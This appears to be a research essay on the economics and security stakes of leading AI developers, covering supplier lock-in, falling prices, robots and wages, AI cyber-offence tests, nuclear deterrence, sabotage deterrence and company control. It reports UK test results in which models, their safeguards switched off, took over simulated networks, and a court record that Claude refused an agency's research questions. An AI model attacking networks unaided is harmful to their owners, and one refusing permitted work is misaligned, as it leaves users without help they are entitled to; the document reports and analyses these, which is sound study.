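Some businesses would find it very hard to change AI supplier. In a poll of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). To switch, a business may have to connect the new model to its databases, rewrite its instructions to suit the model and have lawyers approve how it handles data. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected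 to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within 6 to 12 months, while these obstacles to switching remain.

But losing a supplier suddenly is harder than making a planned move, and many businesses already pay more than one AI supplier. The best data come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to American companies and can see what they buy. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reports that 43.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 55.9% paid for any AI, so at least 28.5% paid both, which is more than half of the businesses that bought AI. A company that already pays two suppliers can move much of its work from one to the other without signing a new contract.

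OpenAI was first in this market but could not keep Anthropic out. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of paying businesses in April 2026. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports from Ramp's data that Anthropic's share rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October, while OpenAI's was unchanged at 40.6%. Anthropic therefore seems to have grown mostly by adding customers, many of whom kept paying OpenAI.

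In these percentages, a business that spends $20 counts the same as one that spends $20 million. Kharazian finds that 1% of companies account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a few large customers could change the ranking by revenue without changing the ranking by number of customers. Businesses have also told him that the customer usually has the stronger position in contract negotiations. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering lower prices to companies that commit to a minimum amount for several years.

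### What ChatGPT's users and Google's products are worth

Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gain little from one another, so it lacks the strong network effect of a telephone system. A chatbot answers a question equally well however many people use it. Users may still stay out of habit, or because ChatGPT has stored their past conversations and preferences. A large audience also gives OpenAI more feedback and software makers more reason to connect their products to ChatGPT.

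A large audience matters more directly for advertising. Only about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it. OpenAI says its new advertising business has reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, or about $2.50 a year per weekly user. If that figure rose to $25, advertising would bring in $30 billion a year, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to keep the service free. A smaller rival would have fewer users to show advertisements to, so it would find it harder to fund a free service this way.

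Google has a different advantage, which comes from being large and established and wouldn't depend on reaching AGI first. People come across Gemini in products they already use, without having to choose an AI company. In Lieberman's terms, Google is a fast follower, an established company that lets a newcomer test the market and then uses its own distribution to catch up. Alphabet also made a net profit of $62.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mint, so it could keep the price of Gemini low for years.

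### How quickly prices fall

The price of processing a given amount of text with AI of the same performance fell by 97% in under two years, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, according to Morningstar figures in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut that of Claude Opus by 20% in September. A company that first reached a given level of performance in 2024 could therefore charge only a small fraction of its original price for it two years later.

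Lower prices do not reduce revenue if usage grows enough to compensate. It did for most of 2026, but in August and September spending by businesses on Ramp hardly grew. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October the average price per token fell by 21% and spending rose by 1.65%, which implies that customers used about 29% more tokens for almost no extra money. Three months is too short to establish a trend, but these months show how fast the benefit of better models can pass from developers to customers.

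Developers can still charge much more for the best models. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue, according to figures from the software organisation Mozilla in Tech Policy Press. Closed models therefore earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of work. Customers must be paying the difference partly for quality and partly for convenience, because a business that runs an open model itself has to pay for the chips and staff.

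Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj anticipated much of this in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They asked whether developers could control the knowledge behind their models, and whether newcomers would need infrastructure and skills that established companies could withhold. They expected control over infrastructure to leave the market to a few large companies. They thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant that gave models away to weaken its rivals.

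Two years later, a few companies do collect most of the revenue. But the infrastructure did not protect the leaders of 2024, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI using computing power rented from established companies. Several Chinese developers have filled much of the "rogue" role by publishing open-weight models. On this evidence, a first developer could expect large profits while it stayed ahead and a share of a crowded market afterwards. An automated researcher could change that if it kept the company ahead for years.

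### What customers have gained so far

What customers pay for AI is easier to measure than what they get out of it. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from that year in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. Ramp put the share of businesses that pay for AI at 55.9%. The two figures are compatible, because the organisations in the McKinsey survey were often large and employees can use free tools, but neither figure measures productivity.

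Ramp's data suggest that most AI work at businesses still starts with an employee during working hours, and that the gains come mainly from helping that person work faster. Sunday's share of the tokens that businesses used fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. If agents were doing much of the work unsupervised, they would keep going at weekends, and Sunday's share would be higher.

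Anthropic uses its own product, Claude, more heavily than almost any other company does. Its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. But the amount of code is a poor measure of useful output, and revenue per employee rose mainly because demand for Claude grew. Few other companies could expect similar results.

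Projected gains for the whole economy are much larger than any measured so far. The research firm IDC estimates that AI will have a cumulative impact of $22.5 trillion on the world economy through 2031, and Anthropic told investors that this was probably too low. Spread over six years, that is $3.75 trillion a year, about 3% of the world's economic output. Anthropic and OpenAI's latest combined annualized revenue, about $131 billion, is 3.5% of that yearly amount. If IDC is even roughly right, most of the gain will go to companies and people that own no share in either developer.

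### Does the inventor's country gain most?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from general-purpose technologies by adopting them widely, rather than by inventing them first. A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or electricity, raises productivity in many industries, but slowly, because each industry has to redesign its machines, train its workers and agree on standards. In Ding's account, the countries that pulled ahead had many ordinary engineers who could do this work, even if the most famous inventors lived elsewhere.

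His example from 1870 to 1914 compares Germany with the United States. German companies led the world in synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals, which looked like the industry of the future. American companies were behind in chemistry but spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, from sewing machines to bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineering societies standardised parts such as screws. By 1914 the United States had overtaken Britain in productivity, but Germany had not.

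For AI, this would mean that the number of hospitals, factories and small businesses able to use a good model matters more than which country's company trained the best one. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the leader's model, so most countries could soon get something similar. A country with a mediocre AI industry but well-trained engineers could then gain more than the leader's country.

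But AI might break this pattern, because it could do the engineers' work itself. If a model could redesign a factory's software and teach its staff, a shortage of trained people would no longer slow its spread, and access to the best model would matter more. The owner of a model can also withdraw it, whereas the inventor of a machine tool could not shut down every copy abroad. In summer 2026 Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models, and had to switch them off for everyone to comply in time, according to Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra, quoted by ITPro. A four-month-old open model limits the damage from losing access, but it would be a poor substitute if progress became much faster.

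So far Ding's argument fits the evidence better. Even at Anthropic, people still supervise nearly all the AI's work, and in most businesses they also have to decide what to use it for.

### What would capable robots change?

Language models mainly do work that people do at a computer. If they replaced many office workers, some of those people could look for jobs in building, nursing or warehouses, but capable robots could do those jobs too. In ageing societies, robots might at first do jobs for which employers cannot find workers, as Mint suggests, in which case they would displace few people.

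Whether an employer buys a robot depends on what an hour of its work costs. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 a year, including its purchase price, repairs and electricity, and runs for 4,000 hours, which comes to $5 an hour. If it works half as fast as a person, it costs $10 to do what a person does in an hour. If one employee on $25 an hour has to watch five robots, that adds another $10, for a total of $20, still less than the $25 the employer would pay a worker to do the job. If the employee can watch only two, the total rises to $35 and the employer keeps its workers. Because less reliable robots need more watching, reliability affects wages as much as the price of the robot does.

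Once robots can do a job well for $10 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more for the same work. Wages could still rise in jobs that robots cannot do, because cheaper goods leave customers with more money to spend on other things. The overall effect depends on how many such jobs remain and whether the displaced workers can do them.

Economists have measured these effects only for ordinary industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that in American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth and colleagues, 2021) found no fall in total employment in Germany, because new service jobs made up for those lost in manufacturing. These robots could each do only a few jobs. A robot that could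 also do the new service jobs might make such a recovery much harder, but nobody has been able to measure this yet.

Robots would also change how income is divided between workers and owners. A warehouse with $10 million a year left after paying for supplies might spend $6 million on wages, leaving $4 million for its owners. If it replaced half its staff with robots that cost $1 million a year, wages would fall to $3 million and the owners' income would rise to $6 million. If rival warehouses did the same, they would compete on price and customers would get some of that gain. The robot maker would get only the $1 million, and competition among robot makers would reduce that too. China could therefore make most of the world's robots while much of the income from them went to warehouse and factory owners in other countries.

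Ownership of the leading AI developers is already concentrated. Anthropic's seven founders hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not binding. People without shares could benefit from lower prices, or from taxes on profits if their government spent the money on them. Workers in countries that import both the models and the robots would have the weakest claim on the profits, because much of that money would be taxed in other countries.

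## What military advantage would the first developer give its country?

The first company to build a much more capable AI model could give its country an advantage in cyber operations, where testers have measured rapid progress, though rivals might catch up within months. The effect on intelligence work, robots and weapons research is less certain, because there are few comparable measurements. Armed forces would also have to buy the system, connect it to their equipment and train people to use it. Before that, the government and the company would have to agree on terms. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic failed to agree, and the department excluded Anthropic's models from military supply chains.

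### Cyber operations

A cyber operation breaks into an opponent's computers to disable them or steal information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can do this without human help. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

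According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the network attack test, and did so in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no staff looking for intruders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

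Anthropic's lead on this test was short. About three weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs are too few to tell whether a model that succeeds three times is better than one that succeeds twice.

AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Progress was then even faster with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Both models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could no longer use those tasks to measure how much further the models had advanced.

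AISI therefore spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the well-protected network of a company that does sensitive research, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, so doing well on an undefended network did not mean a model could break into a defended one.

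The table shows AISI's results. It includes a later version of Mythos Preview and a second test, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

| Test | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
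| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A government could afford thousands of such attempts at once.

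Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

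Breaking into a company network is also easier than achieving a military result. To shut down an enemy's air defences at a chosen hour, an attacker would have to understand unfamiliar military equipment and keep undetected access until then. AISI's tests do not measure most of these abilities.

### Who can use the strongest cyber models?

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, its policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and how to respond. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can earn this rating either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considers its December results consistent with the rating.

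OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities. A programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend access to more network defenders. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales to defenders a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to widen access despite the safety concerns.

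A restricted model gives a government an advantage only until its opponents have something similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw an open model once others have downloaded it, and any army could run one on its own computers.

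A country's gain in those months depends on how quickly it can use its access for defence. Attackers can use a model to find software flaws, but so can the people who repair the software. If a government used the model to protect its power grid and military networks before rivals had an equivalent, it could still benefit after they caught up. If it only collected flaws for future attacks, it could lose the use of them whenever someone else found and repaired them. Many organisations repair flaws slowly, so attackers would probably benefit first, as long as they knew which systems remained unprotected.

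### Intelligence analysis and military planning

Armed forces collect more satellite pictures, intercepted messages and drone video than their analysts can examine. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image recognition to find vehicles and people in drone video. Language models can translate messages, summarise reports and compare possible plans. The Pentagon and its contractors had built Claude into military information systems before the dispute with Anthropic, according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

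This shows that armed forces use frontier models, but not how much the models have improved their decisions. Even a fairly accurate model can create a lot of work for analysts. Suppose it examines 10,000 pictures a day, ten of which show a missile launcher. If it finds nine of the ten but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, analysts receive about 109 alerts, and only nine are real. A better model could reduce the false alarms, but so could a better camera or a second picture from another angle.

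Advanced AI is more likely to give a country faster analysis than accurate predictions. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a talk in which Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND raised the possibility of AI that could accurately predict the outcomes of complex scenarios. A government with such a system might know which threats an opponent would give in to. But wars depend on information that each side hides, and an opponent can change its plans once it suspects they have been predicted.

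### Drones and robots

In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen, so they can reach it even if jamming cuts their radio link. Fully autonomous weapons would also choose the target, and they are one of the uses Anthropic refused to allow.

A lead in frontier models helps a country build such weapons only indirectly. A small drone has little power for computing, so it has to run a small model. It cannot rely on a frontier model in a distant data centre if the enemy is jamming its signals. The frontier model can still help engineers write the drone's software and create simulated battles for training, much as Gemini 4 Argon created simulations for Google's robots. It could also help a command post coordinate hundreds of drones, as long as their communication links worked.

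Once the software works, the number of machines matters more. An army that can replace 10,000 lost drones in a month may defeat one with slightly more accurate drones and no replacements. China's lead in manufacturing robots and their parts would help it replace lost machines.

Humanoid robots are further from use in combat than drones. The trial at Mercedes-Benz took place in a factory, but soldiers work in mud, smoke and ruined buildings while an enemy tries to stop them. A wheeled or tracked machine can carry ammunition more cheaply and is less likely to fall over. Humanoids may first become useful in military depots and repair shops, where the work resembles what companies already want them to do.

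### Faster weapons research

The largest claims about military advantage depend on AI speeding up the design of new weapons. Kokotajlo, for example, argued for a decisive lead on the assumption that progress would be at least ten times faster. AI's recent results in mathematics make faster design plausible, but most of the time needed to produce a new weapon is spent on work other than design.

Suppose a new missile takes three years to design, four to test and five to manufacture in useful numbers. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to a little over nine. Simulation might shorten the testing too, but engineers would still have to fire real missiles to find out where the simulation was wrong. The F-35 fighter shows how long the later stages can take. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin's design in 2001, after a prototype had flown, and the first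 American squadron was not ready for combat until 2015.

Software weapons can arrive much sooner, because copying a program takes seconds. An AI lead is therefore likely to affect cyber operations years before it affects ships or aircraft. The timing for cheap drones falls between the two, since a factory can change their software overnight and their design within weeks.

Better research tools could also help a country's enemies. Mitre discusses the danger that AI could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. If a developer sold such a model before it had good safeguards, the developer's own country could become less safe.

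### Could an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), prepared for a Senate subcommittee, lists as its first problem the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack so effective that the victim could not strike back with a cyber attack of its own. The other four problems are broader shifts in power, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. Mitre warns that progress on one problem may make others worse. For instance, a government that hurried to get a wonder weapon first could increase instability.

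Stopping a nuclear counterattack would be much harder than stopping a cyber one. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects enough of the other's weapons to survive a first strike. The United States, Russia and several other countries keep some of their missiles on submarines so that an attacker cannot find them all. If a country had eight such submarines at sea and an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all eight only about two times in three. Even at 99%, at least one submarine would survive about one time in 13, and a single submarine can carry dozens of nuclear warheads.

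The calculation assumes that the attacker succeeds or fails separately against each submarine. A new way of seeing through seawater might reveal them all at once, which would improve the attacker's odds. But the attacker could not test a full strike and would have to trust a system never used in war. Cutting the submarines off from their government might not prevent retaliation either. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

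On this evidence, an AI lead of a few months would be very unlikely to make it safe to attack a major nuclear power. The lead could still make nuclear war more likely. A government that feared it was about to lose its missiles might spread them out, put them on higher alert or let more officers order a launch, and each step would increase the risk of a mistake. The leading country could also gain an advantage in espionage or a conventional war without giving its opponent enough reason to use nuclear weapons.

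### What the American nuclear monopoly teaches

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. This four-year lead did not let the United States dictate Soviet policy. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in 1948. The American and British governments responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

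One reason was that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. In mid-1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs and few aircraft that could carry them. The Soviet Union had a large army in Europe and could have advanced westwards while under attack. Most American leaders also did not want to start another war, especially one that would kill huge numbers of civilians in a country that had recently been their ally. The case shows that a lead in one weapon is hard to turn into control over another country, even for a government that has already used the weapon.

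The atomic bomb could do little except destroy or threaten to destroy, but AI could also help a government spy, manufacture or persuade without killing anyone. A government would have fewer reasons to hold back from these uses. Bombs were also scarce and slow to build, while a developer can run many copies of a model as soon as it has enough chips.

Other differences make an AI monopoly less powerful than the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons when that monopoly began, but the main rivals of the United States have them now. An atomic explosion was also unmistakable, so the Soviet government knew what the weapon could do. An AI leader would have to convince its rivals that a secret model could do what the leader claimed, and demonstrating a cyber weapon can show its victims which flaws to repair. The American nuclear monopoly also lasted four years, far longer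 than recent leads in AI.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries would not wait for a rival to gain such power. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang later joined Meta. They expect that if one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that knowing this would deter every country from trying. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction.

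The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a country that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could threaten its rivals' security if it kept control of the AI and endanger every country if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. They could begin with spying and cyber attacks, and in the most extreme case bomb the data centres. In this account, the threat of such action might be enough to stop the project.

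Researchers at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have raised objections about detection, unclear limits and escalation, according to Longterm Wiki. Detection is difficult because a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running a model for customers. Satellite images can show the building and its power supply, but not a new algorithm that makes the same chips ten times as effective. A rival might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

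Deterrence also needs a limit that both sides understand. Nuclear powers know that launching a missile at another's territory crosses one. Recursive self-improvement would probably arrive too gradually to provide such a limit. A rival would have no clear point at which to act, since it could choose the moment when AI leads 50% of a developer's research, or 90%, or when the research needs no human supervision. Acting too early would mean attacking an ordinary company, but an attack may no longer work if the rival waits too long.

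Sabotage can also escalate. A country might treat a minor cyber attack on a laboratory as an annoyance, but would probably treat a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Even a successful strike might only delay the project, because the developer could have copies of the model elsewhere. The attacker would then need to strike again, against an opponent with a stronger reason to retaliate. The leader might also use its AI to protect its data centres from cyber attacks, so only physical attacks would still work.

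Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. This is persuasive as a prediction of how governments would behave, but less so as a reason to expect stability, because the same governments could misread what their rivals were doing. They accept that deterrence needs stabilising measures. If these included inspections that showed what a data centre was doing, governments would have to cooperate on verification before deterrence could work well.

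The uncertain period before AGI may be especially dangerous because a government might attack if it feared that a rival was close to a decisive lead, even if the rival was still years away from one. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines this period, among others, in asking where the greatest risks lie.

### Is a company's lead its government's lead?

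Unlike the atomic bomb, which the US government owned, the leading AI models belong to private companies. Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million of the best programmers. The government could try to buy access, restrict exports or use emergency powers to force the company to cooperate. Each would take time, and the company's staff might resist.

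In 2018, thousands of Google's staff protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published a list of AI applications that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, Google removed that list from its principles. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

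Later that year the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for several kinds of military work, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*. OpenAI had also formed a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other military equipment. These contracts are small for the largest developers. The full $200 million would be about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026, so the Pentagon could not influence the company much just by threatening to stop buying from it.

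The dispute with Anthropic began over who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. In February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept that condition, and the company refused.

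President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The label was a much stronger threat than losing one contract, because it could force military contractors to stop using Claude too. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

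Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology only days before he called it a risk, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Officials had also continued to discuss using Anthropic's Mythos model. In her view, the government could choose another supplier but had gone much further.

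On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Claude might prove unreliable, even without hostile intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

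In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). On 18 November, the Trump administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors who rely on Claude for government work face legal risks unless Anthropic wins.

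Seventeen former national security officials support Anthropic's request. They argue that the exclusion could deprive the government of advanced AI while it competes with China, and could discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The immediate loss to the government is probably modest, because OpenAI and Google have models almost as good as Anthropic's. The loss would be much larger if one company had a lead of a year or more. The Pentagon would then have to accept that company's conditions, try to compel it, or do without the best model.

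### Why the best model may not be enough

France had about as many tanks as Germany in 1940, and some of them had thicker armour and better guns. But many French tanks had no radio, and commanders spread much of the force out to support the infantry. The Germans concentrated their tanks, connected them by radio and practised using them together with aircraft. Germany's advantage came largely from organisation and training. Ding similarly argues that countries gain more from adopting a technology widely than from inventing it.

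Before soldiers can use a new AI model, officials have to negotiate a contract and approve the model for secret networks. Engineers then have to connect it to maps, sensor data and command systems, many of them old and built by different companies. Finally, soldiers need to practise with it until they know when its answers are reliable. Otherwise, commanders may waste time checking every answer, or attack the wrong building because they trusted an answer they should have checked.

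Delays in putting models into military service can outweigh a lead in research. Suppose country A's developers are four months ahead of country B's, but A's army needs 24 months to put a new model into service and B's needs only 12. B's soldiers will then be using a model eight months more advanced than the one A's soldiers have. At the usual rate of progress, eight months is about nine points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That is more than twice the number of points between first and third place on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, though the two indexes use different scales.

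Frequent model releases make this harder. The Pentagon allowed 180 days just to remove Claude, while Anthropic replaced its flagship model, Fable 5.1, after ten weeks. An army that repeated its full approval process for every new model would always be several models behind. It could instead build its systems so that engineers can replace the model without changing the rest, which would also make it less dependent on any one company.

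The country's military would also need to keep working when its AI failed or an enemy attacked the system. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy. An army that had stopped training people to navigate, read maps or plan supplies without AI could be worse off after losing its connection than one that had never had the best model.

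## Does it matter which company is first?

Independent graders find real differences in how carefully the leading developers work. But none has shown that it could control an AI system much more capable than people, and at three of the five largest American developers, one or two people hold most of the votes. Those facts weaken an argument that several founders have used to justify entering the competition.

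### The case for a careful company at the front

Sam Altman gave an early version of the argument in 2015, when he told Elon Musk that someone would develop AI anyway and that it should not be Google. Anthropic's founders reasoned in much the same way when they left OpenAI. The company describes its strategy as a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. For this to justify joining the race, four things have to be true:

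- Others would build powerful AI soon even if the careful company stayed out.
- The careful company can do more good at the front than it could from outside.
- Its entry does not hurry its rivals so much that it cancels this benefit.
- It really is more careful than they are, and will remain so when care is expensive.

Recent leads suggest that if one company stopped, others would still build powerful AI. If Anthropic had closed in November 2026, customers could have turned to an OpenAI or Google model within four points of its best one on the Artificial Analysis index. This is less certain over a longer period, because the people who call powerful AI inevitable have helped to bring it closer. For example, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish did much of the work behind GPT-3 at OpenAI before they co-founded Anthropic.

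A short lead also limits what a careful company can do by being first. If its rivals are two months behind and it holds back a dangerous model, someone else will have an equivalent in about two months.

A leading company can still study the newest models for dangers and set an example. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But companies can also copy a retreat from safety commitments. By July 2026, all three companies and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

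The evidence that a new competitor speeds up the others is fairly strong. For example, Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Anthropic at first tried to avoid speeding up its competitors. It had a working version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research until other companies' public models were nearly as good. But its strategy also requires it to be at the front, and by 2026 its own releases set the pace.

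A careful developer can raise the overall risk of catastrophe by joining the race if its entry hurries its rivals. Suppose the careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finished first, and any other developer would have a 20% chance. If the careful one joins and has a 30% chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. But if its entry hurries the others and raises their risk to 25%, the overall risk becomes 20.5%.

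Every competitor can also believe that it is the careful one. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with founders who distrusted an existing developer. In March 2023 Musk registered xAI and then signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. These founders may all have been sincere, but they cannot all have been right that theirs was the careful company, and the belief is convenient for anyone who already wants to build powerful AI.

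An outsider can learn more about a company from who could overrule its management, and from how independent experts grade its work, than from its promises. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

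### Who could overrule the management?

The table compares the five largest American developers. The last column gives the smallest number of people who could win an ordinary shareholder vote or, at OpenAI, control the board that appoints the company's directors.

| Company | Who holds the decisive votes | Fewest people needed |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, 85.1% in May 2026 | 1 |
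| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% in 2025 | 1 |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half between them in 2025 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, 50.1% | 4 |
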